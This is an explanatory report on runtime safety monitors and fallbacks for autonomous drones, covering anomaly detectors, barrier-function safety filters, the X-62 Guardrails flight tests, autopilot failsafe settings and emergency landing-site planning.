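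Residuals can miss a slow drift. If the position estimate drifts by 0.5 m/s, each prediction starts from a position that is already wrong, so the residual over 0.1 seconds is only 5 cm, even though the total error reaches 30 m after a minute. Residuals also miss a bad plan that the drone follows accurately. After the planner's mix-up of metres and feet, the drone would follow its path into the hillside with almost no residual until impact.

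Engineers can also train a network on normal flights instead of writing the model by hand. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier examples. Sindhwani and colleagues trained a system on normal delivery flights, and it detected disabled actuators, invalid commands and high winds in flight logs. Shar and colleagues trained a network on sequences of normal flight states to detect faulty sensors, motor outputs and signals. Both teams tested their systems on faults they had inserted, which may be easier to detect than faults that develop on their own.

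### Recognising unfamiliar input

A learned component can give a wrong answer when its input differs from its training data. This happened with Cofer's taxiing aircraft when a network trained on morning images ran in the afternoon. A monitor can check the input for such differences before the vehicle's motion goes wrong.

One method uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Engineers train it on the same images as the component it guards, so it rebuilds similar images accurately but usually does worse on others. The monitor outputs the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and rebuilt images. A large error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Stocco and colleagues, whose work Khatiri and colleagues summarise, applied this method to camera images from self-driving cars to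 predict collisions and departures from the road. On the delivery flight, it might raise an alarm when snow covers the village and the network that chooses a landing spot was trained only on images of summer fields.

Another method makes the component estimate its own uncertainty. A *Bayesian neural network* has a range of likely values for each internal weight instead of a single value, and the spread of its answers shows how uncertain it is. Researchers distinguish uncertainty caused by the scene, such as when fog hides the ground, from uncertainty caused by gaps in training, such as when a type of roof was not in the training data. More training reduces only the second kind. Khatiri and colleagues note that the planning and control software typically ignores these estimates, so the drone can act on an uncertain reading of the camera image as if it were certain.

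A much simpler check restricts the conditions in which the component may run. Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, suggest monitoring limits such as daytime only or certain phases of flight. This would let engineers use a learned component that works only in a narrow range of conditions. On Cofer's aircraft, a check of the time could have stopped the network from running at four in the afternoon, which it had not been trained for, but would not have detected fog at nine in the morning.

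All these checks can miss a network's errors on inputs that look familiar. A network may fail to detect a person standing under a tree in an ordinary summer field, and neither the image nor the time of day would trigger a monitor. The checks can also raise an alarm over something new but harmless, such as a field that a farmer has just covered with plastic sheeting.

### Hesitation in the commands

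A planner in difficulty may send the drone left, then right, then left again. Khatiri and colleagues call this *decision uncertainty* and define it as the likelihood that the control system makes inconsistent, unsteady or contradictory decisions within a short time. A monitor can look for it in the planner's commands and needs no information about how the planner works.

The team simulated about 5,000 flights with PX4 and its obstacle-avoidance module, which relied on one forward-facing stereo camera. Each mission had three waypoints, two box-shaped obstacles and no wind. A search program moved, turned and resized one of the boxes to find layouts the drone would struggle with, and ran each layout nine times because the results varied. The team also used flights from an older version of the program, which concentrated on dangerous layouts.

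Three of the researchers then labelled two test sets by hand and settled disagreements by majority vote. They labelled a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle, or within 3 m on a path with a high risk of collision. They labelled a flight uncertain if part of the path was erratic. The first test set was more varied, and the second came from the older search program.

Finally, the team built a detector called Superialist, an autoencoder that reads only the heading in the planner's commands. Each input covers 5 seconds and contains 25 headings. The training data came from periods when the drone was well clear of obstacles, so a large reconstruction error means the drone is turning unusually. Heading was more informative than position because this drone had to turn its only camera to look around. The signal might be weaker in a drone with cameras on all sides.

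| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Uncertain flights | 32 | 166 |
| Flights both unsafe and uncertain | 16 | 123 |
| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 13 (52%) | 120 (87%) |
| Safe flights with an alarm | 17 (10%) | 42 (10%) |

Superialist was good at detecting hesitation. It caught 84% of the uncertain flights in the first set and 93% in the second, and at least 90% of its alarms were correct in both. It was worse at predicting danger, since only 43% of its alarms in the first set and 74% in the second were on unsafe flights. Detecting hesitation better would not solve this problem. In the first set, half of the uncertain flights were safe, because the drone hesitated and then found a way through. In 9 of the 25 unsafe flights, the drone followed a dangerous path without clear hesitation, which this kind of monitor cannot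 detect.

In the first set, the first alarm came an average of 50 seconds before the drone was within 1 m of an obstacle. In the second set, the average was 42 seconds. The warnings were this long partly because the drone was moving slowly. In one flight, it hovered and turned in a confined space for about three and a half minutes between the first alarm and the danger. Superialist also averages the error over four overlapping windows, which together cover 12.5 seconds. At full speed, the ridge drone would fly almost 190 m in that time. The method therefore suits a drone stuck in front of trees better than one flying fast towards a hillside.

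The search program also made dangerous flights far more common than they would be in a delivery service. If one flight in a thousand were unsafe and the detector raised an alarm on 10% of safe flights, there would be more than 100 false alarms for each correct one. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on open routes, where the drone is unlikely to hesitate. In the training data, only 39 of the 17,191 windows from obstacle-free periods exceeded the alarm threshold, and all 39 came from flights in which the drone was hesitating.

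### Slow recovery in a damaged drone

A drone can also follow its path well while its airframe is close to instability. The controller compensates until a small disturbance exceeds what it can correct. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) looked for a warning in the rotor speeds. They used *critical slowing down*, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches instability. Scientists have also studied this effect in the climate and in living things.

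In the simplest model, each disturbance shrinks by a constant factor φ at every time step:

x(t+1) = φ · x(t) + new random disturbance

When φ is 0.5, a disturbance halves in one step. When φ is 0.9, halving takes between six and seven steps, and when φ is 1, the disturbance never dies away. In this model, φ is also the correlation between each reading and the next, called the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, so a monitor can estimate it from the readings without a model of the drone.

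To test the idea, the team flew a small quadrotor indoors with no damage and with 10% or 15% damage to the blades of one propeller. The drone hovered, flew in circles of 3 m radius, and flew between the corners of an imaginary box, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. At about 30% damage, it consistently lost control and shot upwards with its rotor speeds oscillating. This sometimes happened at 15% damage in demanding manoeuvres. The analysis used 247 crash-free flights of about a minute each.

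The researchers took 500 rotor-speed readings a second, subtracted a moving average to remove slow trends, and calculated the autocorrelation over a sliding window of 0.6 seconds. They then took the median for each rotor on each flight. A randomly chosen median from a damaged drone was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time with 10% damage and 76% of the time with 15% damage, compared with the 50% expected if damage made no difference. At 10% damage, the drone still followed its path almost as closely as an undamaged one, so a monitor that only compared its actual path with its predicted path would probably have missed the damage.

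The results are statistically clear, but the readings overlap too much for a single reading to justify a takeover. Even at 15% damage, the typical increase was only 0.027 on a scale from -1 to 1. But the comparison understates the method's sensitivity because it pools the readings from all four rotors. In the flights that van Beers and colleagues show rotor by rotor, most of the increase came from the damaged rotor. A monitor that compared each rotor with its own past readings might do better.

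The measure also detected weaknesses that had not been introduced deliberately. Damage to a rear propeller raised the autocorrelation more than damage to a front one, probably because the battery sat towards the back and made the rear rotors work harder. A second quadrotor, flown by hand with different control software, could hover with 55% damage. Its autocorrelation also rose, but only at higher levels of damage. A fixed limit on damage is therefore hard to set, because the danger from the same broken blade can depend on the controller.

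With the fan on, the team found it hard to tell 10% damage from the effect of the wind, although 15% damage still stood out. This would be a problem on the ridge, where the wind is stronger and less regular. The measure also has to be compared with readings from the healthy drone, so it would miss a drone that was close to instability when it left the factory. It does not show what is causing the problem or how close the drone is to losing control. The team calculated it after the flights, and comparing levels of damage does not show how many seconds of warning a drone would get. *Loss-of-Control Detection of a Quadrotor Using Critical Slowing Down Theory*, another Delft study, tries to strengthen the warning by combining this type of measure with other signs, such as a lag in the motors, in a single stability score.

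The fallback has to fly with the same broken propeller, so a takeover helps with this kind of fault only if the fallback flies differently from the primary controller. The highest readings came during aggressive manoeuvres, so a fallback that slows down and lands gently could keep control where the primary controller would lose it.

### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the drone has 3.6 false takeovers an hour. With ten separate monitors of this quality, it would have 36.

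Engineers often require several alarms in a row before a takeover. If the errors are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is one in a trillion, or about one false takeover in 28 million hours. The third alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and the ridge drone flies 3 m in that time at full speed.

But sensor errors are rarely independent. A satellite signal that bounces off a rock face can give a wrong position for several seconds, and a gust can last as long. Suppose one check in 10,000 still gives a false alarm overall, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing at the next check. The false alarms then come in runs of ten on average, with 0.36 runs an hour. Of these runs, 81% (0.9²) last at least three checks and trigger a takeover. The drone therefore has 0.29 false takeovers an hour, or about one every three and a half hours. The rule prevents only about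 a fifth of the false takeovers that these runs would otherwise cause.

The monitor could remove all but one in a thousand of these runs by waiting 6.6 seconds, but the drone would fly 99 m in that time. Comparing sensors that fail for different reasons is usually better. A reflected signal can give a satellite receiver a false height but does not affect a barometer, so the two are unlikely to give the same false height at the same moment.

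The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the drone does after each one. By default, most PX4 failsafes make a multirotor hover for a set time before they act, so that the operator can step in. A false alarm then delays the flight by a few seconds if the operator overrides it. Lazarus and colleagues used a parachute as the fallback, so a false alarm would end the delivery.

### Unintended behaviour that breaks no rule

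Unsafe behaviour is easier to define than unintended behaviour. Hitting a hillside is a failure on any errand, but whether a drone has landed in the right place depends on where it was meant to go. Suppose the order system gives the ridge drone the coordinates of the wrong village. The drone crosses the crest at a safe height, follows its path closely, sees familiar fields, flies smoothly and lands in a clear meadow with plenty of charge. None of the four kinds of monitor would raise an alarm, because they check only the conditions engineers have given them, and those don't include the customer's address.

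Engineers could add a check that compares the end of the route with the address on the order. The address would have to come from a separate source, since a monitor that used the same wrong coordinates as the planner would miss the error. The check would catch only wrong destinations. Detecting a drone that photographed the neighbours' gardens on its way to the right house would require another rule, and engineers would have to anticipate the need for it. Even PX4, an old and widely used autopilot, had no check for an unexpected loss of height until version 1.18.

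For conventional software, engineers can start from written requirements. Schopferer and colleagues describe runtime monitoring as checking a component's inputs and outputs over time against a formal specification, a precise statement of what the component should do. But they leave open how to define and monitor the intended behaviour of a learned component. Engineers often train a network because they cannot write down what it should do, and then they cannot write the monitor's specification either.

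### Simple rules or learned monitors

Simple rules have the advantage that people can check them. An inspector can trace a geofence margin of 40 m back to the drone's speed and braking ability, and the code is small enough that engineers may be able to prove it correct. A rule also needs no training data, so a change of scenery does not affect it. Schopferer and colleagues argue that a certified monitor could keep a drone within its operating limits, so that its learned components would need less checking. Their institute has tested such a monitor in flight, on a programmable chip aboard an unmanned helicopter.

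The case for learned monitors is that some warning signs, such as an unfamiliar landing site or a hesitant turn, are too complicated for a rule. Superialist found most of the hesitant flights from a single signal. It could also work with other planners because it reads only their commands, although it might need new training for each.

However, a learned monitor has some of the weaknesses of the software it guards. The threshold for Superialist's alarms has no physical basis, as the team chose it from the range of errors in normal flights. The detector also missed a larger share of the hesitant flights in the more varied test set (16%, against 7% in the other). None of the simulated flights had wind, so gusts over a ridge might trigger alarms by themselves. The Delft measure is a fixed calculation that needs no training and that anybody can inspect, but somebody still has to choose a threshold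 from healthy flights.

A drone can use both rule-based and learned monitors if the learned monitor has less authority. An alarm from the learned monitor could make the drone slow down or hover, but only a rule could open the parachute, and the learned monitor could never cancel a rule's alarm. A false alarm from the learned monitor would then delay the ridge drone and use some battery charge. If the learned monitor failed to detect a danger, the rules would still work as before.

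## Correcting a command instead of taking over

A full takeover discards the primary controller's entire command, including the safe parts. If the ridge drone's planner commands fast forward flight with a slightly too steep descent, the fallback replaces both. A *safety filter* sits between the primary controller and the motors and changes each command only as much as safety requires. The primary controller keeps flying the drone, and most of its commands pass through unchanged.

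Many of these filters use a *control barrier function*. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the method, which has three steps:

1. Engineers write a function h of the drone's state that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it.
2. At each time step, the filter works out which commands keep the rate of change of h at or above −αh, where α is a positive number that the engineers choose.
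3. Of those commands, the filter picks the one nearest to the primary's request. If the request is already allowed, it passes through unchanged.

Deep inside the safe set, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly, but at the boundary h is zero, so it is not allowed to fall at all. A drone that starts inside the set therefore stays inside, as long as the model is right and the drone can always carry out at least one allowed command.

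### A height floor in numbers

Suppose the ridge drone must stay at least 30 m above the valley floor, so h is its height minus 30 m. In a simplified model, the command instantly sets the drone's vertical speed. The rule then limits the descent speed to αh. The table uses an α of 0.5 per second and a primary that constantly commands a descent of 8 m/s.

| Height | h | Fastest allowed descent | Descent after filtering |
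|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 20 m | 10 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 40 m | 10 m | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 32 m | 2 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 30 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The filter starts to intervene at 46 m. From there, the distance to the floor halves every 1.4 seconds, so the drone never crosses it. Commands to climb always pass through.

A larger α lets the drone descend at full speed for longer but makes the correction harsher. With an α of 2 per second, the filter would not slow the drone until 34 m, but the drone would then have to decelerate at 16 m/s², compared with 4 m/s² in the example. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same choice between a gentle response that starts early and an abrupt one that starts close to the boundary.

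If the height estimate is 3 m too high, the drone settles at 27 m. In air sinking at 1 m/s, it would settle at 28 m, where the 1 m/s climb required by the rule only cancels the sinking air. Engineers can raise the floor or build the worst expected wind into the rule, but both make the drone more cautious on calm days. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead presents a filter that estimates the disturbance during operation. In the paper's simulations, this filter kept to the safety limit, while one that ignored the disturbance broke it.

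### Allowing for momentum and tilt

A real drone cannot change its speed instantly, so h has to account for the stopping distance. For a drone flying towards a rock face, h can be the distance to the rock minus v² / (2a). Suppose the drone is flying at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and α is 0.5 per second. At 30 m from the rock, the filter lets it hold its speed but not accelerate. If it is still flying at 10 m/s at 20 m, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and if it is still at that speed at 10 m, it must brake as hard as it can.

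A multirotor cannot command its horizontal acceleration directly. Its motors rotate it, which changes its tilt, and the tilt accelerates it sideways. A motor command therefore has no immediate effect on how fast the drone approaches a wall, so the basic rule cannot be used to distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones. *Higher-order* barrier functions solve this by also limiting how the rate of change itself changes, and so on until the motor command appears in the calculation.

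Llanes and colleagues point out that even this can fail for a hovering multirotor, because changing a level drone's thrust does not accelerate it sideways. Their filter simulates the fallback from the current state and allows only commands after which the fallback could still reach a region that engineers have proved safe. In their flight test, the primary sent two quadrotors to the same point and the filter kept them apart. The primary chose its route without the fallback, which flies the drone only if the filter cannot find an allowed command.

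### Geofences and their buffers

A geofence works like a height floor, except that h measures the horizontal distance to the fence. *Control Barrier Function Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Dual Relative Degree* (2025) tested this on a real quadrotor. The planned path swung 1 m to either side of a centre point, and the geofence was 0.2 m from that point. The drone followed the path closely while it stayed inside the fence, and the filter held the drone back whenever the path crossed the fence.

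ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, already has a simpler filter of this kind. ArduPilot's *Copter Object Avoidance* page explains that the software mostly reduces the commanded speed as the drone nears a barrier. In one test, the drone stopped 2 m from the fence however fast it approached, because the software had data on its speed, its distance from the fence and how hard it could brake. In a flight mode that does not use GPS, the software has no data on the drone's speed towards the barrier, so it can only make the drone lean away, and a determined pilot can still fly into the obstacle.

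According to ArduPilot's *Simple Object Avoidance* page, a drone that meets a fence at an angle can slide along it while the pilot keeps steering towards it. But this protection covers modes in which a pilot steers. Automatic missions use separate path-planning methods, so the ridge drone would not have this protection on its planned route.

The buffer between a drone's normal flight area and the line it must not cross has to cover more than the stopping distance. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator* uses a formula from the German aviation authority:

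buffer = satellite error + position-holding error + map error + v · t + v² / (2g · tan φ)

Here v is the ground speed, t is the reaction time, g is the acceleration of gravity and φ is the maximum tilt. The last term is the stopping distance, since a drone that holds its height while tilted by φ brakes at g · tan φ. Unless otherwise noted, the table assumes the ridge drone's braking of 5 m/s² and errors of 3 m in satellite position, 3 m in holding position and 1 m in the map.

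| Conditions | Errors | Reaction distance | Stopping distance | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, still air, 1 s reaction | 7 m | 15 m | 22.5 m | 44.5 m |
| Same, with a 0.2 s reaction | 7 m | 3 m | 22.5 m | 32.5 m |
| Same as the first row, with a satellite error of 20 m | 24 m | 15 m | 22.5 m | 61.5 m |
| Same as the first row, with a 5 m/s tail wind | 7 m | 20 m | 40 m | 67 m |
| 10 m/s, still air, 1 s reaction | 7 m | 10 m | 10 m | 27 m |

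The tail wind increases the buffer by half because it lengthens both the reaction distance and the stopping distance. Slowing down near the fence is the easiest way to shrink the buffer, and a filter does this automatically. However, slowing down does not reduce position errors.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Permit*, had to adapt the German method to a tilt-wing drone, which takes off like a multirotor and cruises on its wings. The method assumed a maximum roll of 30 degrees and motors that could lift twice the drone's weight. Their drone could roll 40 degrees but lift only about 1.5 times its weight. If the drone left its normal flight area, it had to return immediately, and if it then left the buffer, the operator had to terminate the flight. Winged flight determined the size of the buffer because it needed more room than hovering. At the drone's cruising speed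 of 25 m/s, a level turn with 40 degrees of bank has a radius of 76 m.

### The Guardrails tests on a crewed F-16

The best-documented flight tests of a barrier-function filter used a crewed fighter jet rather than a drone. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flights in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. A human pilot acted as the primary controller and tried to break the safety limits.

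Their system, Guardrails, does not search for the nearest allowed command. It repeatedly simulates a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · fallback's command

As long as the margin h is not negative, the weight λ is e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally, but λ rises to 1 as the margin shrinks to zero, where the fallback has full control. At a λ of 0.25, the jet would follow three quarters of the pilot's roll command plus a quarter of the fallback's. Blending needs less computing than finding the nearest safe command, which is useful for a complicated aircraft. However, it can change a command more than safety requires.

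Guardrails completed all 14 test points, over five flights. How much it changed the pilot's inputs depended on the test:

- **Load on the pilot.** The limits were 0.2 and 4 g (multiples of normal gravity). The pilot pulled for far more than 4 g, and Guardrails simply capped the command. The measured load still went over the limits by fractions of a g.
- **Height.** The jet stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 ft (about 5,700 and 6,900 m) while the pilot pushed against both limits. λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always had some control.
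- **Geofence.** The pilot flew straight at the fence, and Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying parallel to it. For the next 25 seconds or so, the pilot tried to roll towards the fence. λ was close to 1, and Guardrails overrode almost all of the pilot's roll command.
- **Combinations.** When the jet approached the geofence and the height floor together, Guardrails rolled it to about 60 degrees and pulled up at 1 to 3 g. In a test with all three kinds of limit, it let the pilot pull up from the floor but capped the request at 4 g.

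Singletary and colleagues attribute the small excesses in load to their simplified model of the jet's controls. They also report that the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept trying to descend past the height floor, as λ rose and fell and shifted control between the pilot and the fallback. A stronger response near the limit would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. In some tests, the jet lost speed rapidly because the system did not control airspeed.

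The safety proof covers a simplified aircraft with no wind. The flights are good evidence that a filter can hold a real aircraft at its limits against hostile commands, but 14 test points are too few to assess rare failures. The flights also took place thousands of metres up, with a pilot who could switch the system off.

### Flights on drones

Before the jet tests, the same research programme tried the blending method on a quadrotor outdoors. The drone stopped from more than 100 km/h without crossing a vertical geofence. Braking at the ridge drone's 5 m/s², it would need 77 m to stop from 100 km/h.

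In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a quadrotor received a constant command to fly forward at 1 m/s along a cluttered hallway. A safety filter steered it around some obstacles and over another until it reached a dead end and hovered. The quadrotor stayed within the limits for every obstacle, but the single barrier function that combined those limits dipped slightly below zero at times, which the paper attributes to modelling errors and changing observations.

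*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) filtered thrust and rotation commands directly, 250 times a second. In three real flights, the primary followed a straight line about 5.5 m long through an area with nine cylindrical obstacles, and the filter pushed the drone sideways around those in its way. The flights took place inside a netted enclosure, where external cameras measured the drone's position 240 times a second. A drone over a ridge has only its own sensors, so its position estimate is likely to be much worse.

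### Filter or switch

Hobbs and colleagues compared a switch and a filter in a simulation of a vehicle accelerating towards a wall. The switch allowed full acceleration until the last safe moment and then applied full braking. The filter reduced the acceleration gradually and stayed slightly further from the limit. Its smoother response is an advantage for a drone with a camera or a fragile parcel.

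A switch is easier to inspect, however, because it makes a yes-or-no decision and then hands the drone to a controller that engineers have tested as a whole. A filter can produce a command that neither controller would have chosen. It also usually has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step, but this need not be slow. Llanes and colleagues solved theirs in under a millisecond.

Both approaches depend on a model. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that a barrier-function filter protects the system whatever the primary controller requests, but only if the model is correct and the filter knows the full state. Errors may matter more for a filter because it can let the drone fly along the boundary of the safe set for minutes. If a fallback moves the drone back into the middle of the set, the drone spends less time where a small error is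 dangerous.

Limited motor power can leave a filter with no safe command. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) warns that constraints a drone could meet with unlimited acceleration may be impossible to meet with real motors. Suppose the ridge drone has to slow its descent at 4 m/s² to stay above a minimum height while braking at 5 m/s² for a geofence. The first manoeuvre alone needs thrust of 1.41 times the drone's weight and the second needs 1.12 times, but together they need 1.5 times. If a heavy parcel limits thrust to 1.45 times the drone's weight, the drone can perform either manoeuvre but not both at once.

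Engineers can reduce such conflicts by making the filter intervene earlier or by designing one safe set that covers all the limits together. Otherwise they have to rank the limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular system that avoids the ground first and deals with the geofence afterwards, even if the aircraft crosses the fence in the meantime. The same conflict arises with a switch, but its designers can choose one fallback manoeuvre in advance and check that it stays within both limits.

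The approaches also differ when the primary keeps steering the drone toward the boundary. With a switch, the drone may chatter between its two controllers. With a filter, it may stay at the boundary indefinitely, like the quadrotor in the dead end, or bob up and down like the F-16. The filter prevents the crash but doesn't correct the plan that caused the problem.

A drone can therefore use both. The filter makes small corrections, and the fallback takes over if no allowed command exists, as in the design by Llanes and colleagues. Engineers could add a time limit, so that the fallback also takes over if the filter has blocked the primary's route for, say, 20 seconds. Without a time limit, if the planner kept choosing a route to a village beyond the geofence, the ridge drone could hover at the fence until the battery rule made it land.

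## What the drone does after a takeover

A takeover only changes which program is flying the drone. The fallback controller must then continue the flight, wait, go somewhere else or come down. The best choice depends on which onboard systems still work and what is below the drone.

### Fallback actions and what they need

The table lists six common actions, ordered roughly by how much working equipment they need. None needs a radio link if the drone carries the necessary data, although a link lets an operator step in.

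| Action | Position | Power | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on a safe route | Position on an up-to-date map | Enough for the rest of the route | Full |
| Hold position | Position relative to the surroundings | Enough for the wait and for whatever follows | Full |
| Return home | Position on a map, and a stored home position | Enough for the whole way back | Enough to cruise and land |
| Divert to a prepared site | Position on a map, and a list of sites | Enough for a shorter trip | Enough to cruise and land |
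| Land at once | Height, and preferably sideways drift | Enough for the descent | Tilt and thrust |
| Terminate the flight | None | None for the motors, a little to release a parachute | None |

Continuing the flight makes sense when the hazard affects only part of the route. Ancel (2024) describes NASA work in which an uncrewed aircraft met a hazard at each of several points and flew on to the next point after the system had dealt with the hazard. But if the ridge drone has lost its radio link, nobody can tell it to get out of the way when a rescue helicopter enters the valley.

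Holding position gives the software or an operator time to choose the next action, but it uses battery charge. Waiting above a road until the battery is empty makes the landing more dangerous. A fixed-wing drone also needs room to circle, and circling can take it across the boundary it was supposed to avoid.

Returning home can be a poor choice late in a flight. If the ridge drone loses its link within sight of the village, returning home takes it back over the ridge, perhaps against the wind, when it could have landed within a minute. Flying to a prepared landing site is shorter, but a meadow surveyed in winter may be full of people at a summer fair.

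Landing immediately needs little battery charge and almost no navigation, but the drone would sink in a reservoir or obstruct cars on a road. Flight termination works even when every other option fails, but the falling drone could kill someone in a village street.

### How PX4 and ArduPilot choose an action

PX4 links each trigger to an action, which the operator can usually change:

| Trigger | Action |
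|---|---|
| Battery charge low | Recommended setting: return at the "critical" level, land at the lower "emergency" level |
| Link to the ground station lost | Ignore, hold, return, land, stop the motors or terminate |
| Geofence crossed | Ignore, warn, hold, return, land or terminate |
| Wind above a set speed | Ignore (the default), warn, hold, return, land or terminate |
| Parachute missing or faulty | Ignore (the default), warn, return or land |
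| Tilt far from the commanded tilt | Terminate, if the operator has enabled this |

When several triggers fire, PX4 takes the most severe action. From least to most severe, the actions are warning, hold, return, land, stopping the motors and termination. For example, if an operator has chosen "return" for the loss of the hand-held controller and "land" for the loss of the ground station, a drone that loses both will land. Because the combinations can be hard to predict, PX4 offers a simulation in which operators can try them out.

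The rule is simple to check, but it ranks actions by how drastically they interrupt the flight, and a more drastic action does not always do more harm. If high wind triggers a landing while a lost link triggers a return, the drone lands even if it is over a reservoir and could have reached the shore. PX4 also ranks termination as more severe than stopping the motors, but only termination can open a parachute, so it is usually the gentler action on a drone that has one.

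Some of PX4's actions continue after their cause has gone. If the drone turns back because its estimated remaining flight time is too short, PX4 does not cancel the return when the estimate improves. This prevents the drone from switching repeatedly between returning and continuing, but a brief error in the battery reading can make it turn back without completing a delivery.

ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* page describes a narrower, basic system for fixed-wing aircraft. It detects loss of the radio-control signal and can optionally detect low voltage or low remaining capacity in one or more batteries. A low battery can trigger a response the operator has programmed, such as returning home. The page lists problems the system does not detect, including an imminent collision with the ground, a failed motor, an autopilot restart in flight and malfunctioning flight software. ArduPilot covers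 extended configurations separately.

Most of PX4's failsafe triggers concern equipment, links and weather, so engineers who want a takeover after a bad decision have to add a monitor that checks the drone's decisions and connect it to one of PX4's failsafe actions. PX4 has an input for an external trigger device, but that input goes to the failure detector, which can trigger flight termination while the drone is in the air.

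### Choosing a landing site in flight

A drone that diverts needs a site it can reach without being likely to hit anybody there. The simplest source is a list of sites that people have checked before the flight. PX4 calls these sites rally points. In one of its settings, PX4 estimates how long it would take to fly home and to the closest eligible rally point, then uses the shorter time to decide how long the drone can safely continue.

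A damaged drone may not be able to reach a safe landing site. NASA's *Safe2Ditch Technology* describes a crash-management system that runs on a small processor aboard a small drone. The system uses knowledge of the local area and the drone's remaining control and battery charge to select a crash site that minimises the risk to people and property, then steers the drone towards it. It needs no help from a pilot or ground station.

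Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, also took account of other air traffic. They simulated a crewed light aircraft, a Cessna 182 with a stopped engine, around Washington, D.C. Their planner first gives each runway a score:

score = 0.5 · reach + 0.1 · headwind + 0.05 · runway size + 0.15 · no commercial traffic + 0.15 · not military

"Reach" is the slope of the straight line from the aircraft down to the start of its final approach, divided by the steepest such slope among the candidates. A steep line means the aircraft has height to spare for flying around risky areas. The last two terms are either 0 or 1. A commercial airport therefore scores 0.15 points lower than an otherwise equal small airfield and needs a reach 0.3 higher to make up the difference. In 1,000 simulated emergencies, the planner most often chose College Park, a small civil airfield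 (314 times), followed by the centrally placed Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (278 times).

The planner then searches for a gliding path to the runway. Tekaslan and Atkins built a map of air traffic from the positions aircraft broadcast on one day in January 2025, and added helicopter corridors, no-fly zones and population density. The search extends the path piece by piece. For each possible next piece, it adds up the time already spent in risky airspace and samples the risk in a 60-degree cone ahead of the aircraft. It also favours pieces that bring the aircraft towards the runway at the right height and heading.

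For comparison, Tekaslan and Atkins used *Dubins paths*, which consist of circular arcs and straight lines and take very little computation. In the table, one second in the riskiest airspace counts as one point of airspace risk. The combined score is a weighted sum of airspace and ground risk.

| | Airspace risk only | Airspace and ground risk |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in which both methods found a path | 975 | 963 |
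| Emergencies in which the search had the lower risk | 621 | 697 |
| Average risk score, search | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| Average risk score, Dubins path | 8.1 | 16.8 |
| Average planning time for the best site | 2.9 s | 9.0 s |
| Longest planning time for the best site | 27.7 s | 54.7 s |
| Chance of beating the Dubins path within 3 s | 62% | 36% |

The two methods performed about equally in another 259 emergencies where only airspace risk was considered. Tekaslan and Atkins set the 3-second limit because a Cessna takes about that long to stabilize after an engine failure. Planning took much longer when the best site failed and the search had to try others, averaging about 16 seconds for airspace risk alone and 30 seconds for both risks.

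The two kinds of risk can also conflict. In one emergency, the search's path avoided arriving airliners but passed over far more people than the Dubins path did, with a ground-risk score of 148 against 27.6. Whether that path counts as better depends on the weights given to each risk, which engineers have to choose before they know where the emergency will happen.

Tekaslan and Atkins assumed that the aircraft could reach at least one site and that the wind was steady and known, but these are the hard parts for the ridge drone. A multirotor cannot glide, so extra height does not increase its range, and whether it can reach a site depends on its charge and the wind. A drone should check which sites it can reach before it scores them, because a wide, empty meadow is useless if the battery runs out on the way.

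Planning time matters less for a multirotor, which can hover while it calculates, than for a winged drone, which would fly 135 m in 9 seconds at 15 m/s. Tekaslan and Atkins suggest calculating landing paths before departure for many points along the planned route, which would suit a delivery drone that flies the same route every day. The drone would still need current information about other traffic and people on the ground. A population map shows roughly where people live, so a hillside can appear empty on the map on a Sunday when 50 hikers are there.

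### When several monitors call for different manoeuvres

A drone near the crest may meet a light aircraft. The monitor for air traffic calls for a descent while the monitor for terrain calls for a climb. NASA developed the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) partly to settle such conflicts. Mark Skoog, who led NASA's side of the project, explained the method in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021):

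1. Each monitor checks for one kind of hazard.
2. When a hazard becomes imminent, its monitor calculates the consequence of not getting control, using a shared set of "rules of behavior".
3. A component called the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence.

The Moral Compass is designed to do very little. Skoog argues that a single program handling every hazard would be as difficult to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to guard. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog list robustness and easier verification as reasons for using several simple monitors. Because separate monitors can conflict, their design needs a switch with several positions and a way to compare consequences.

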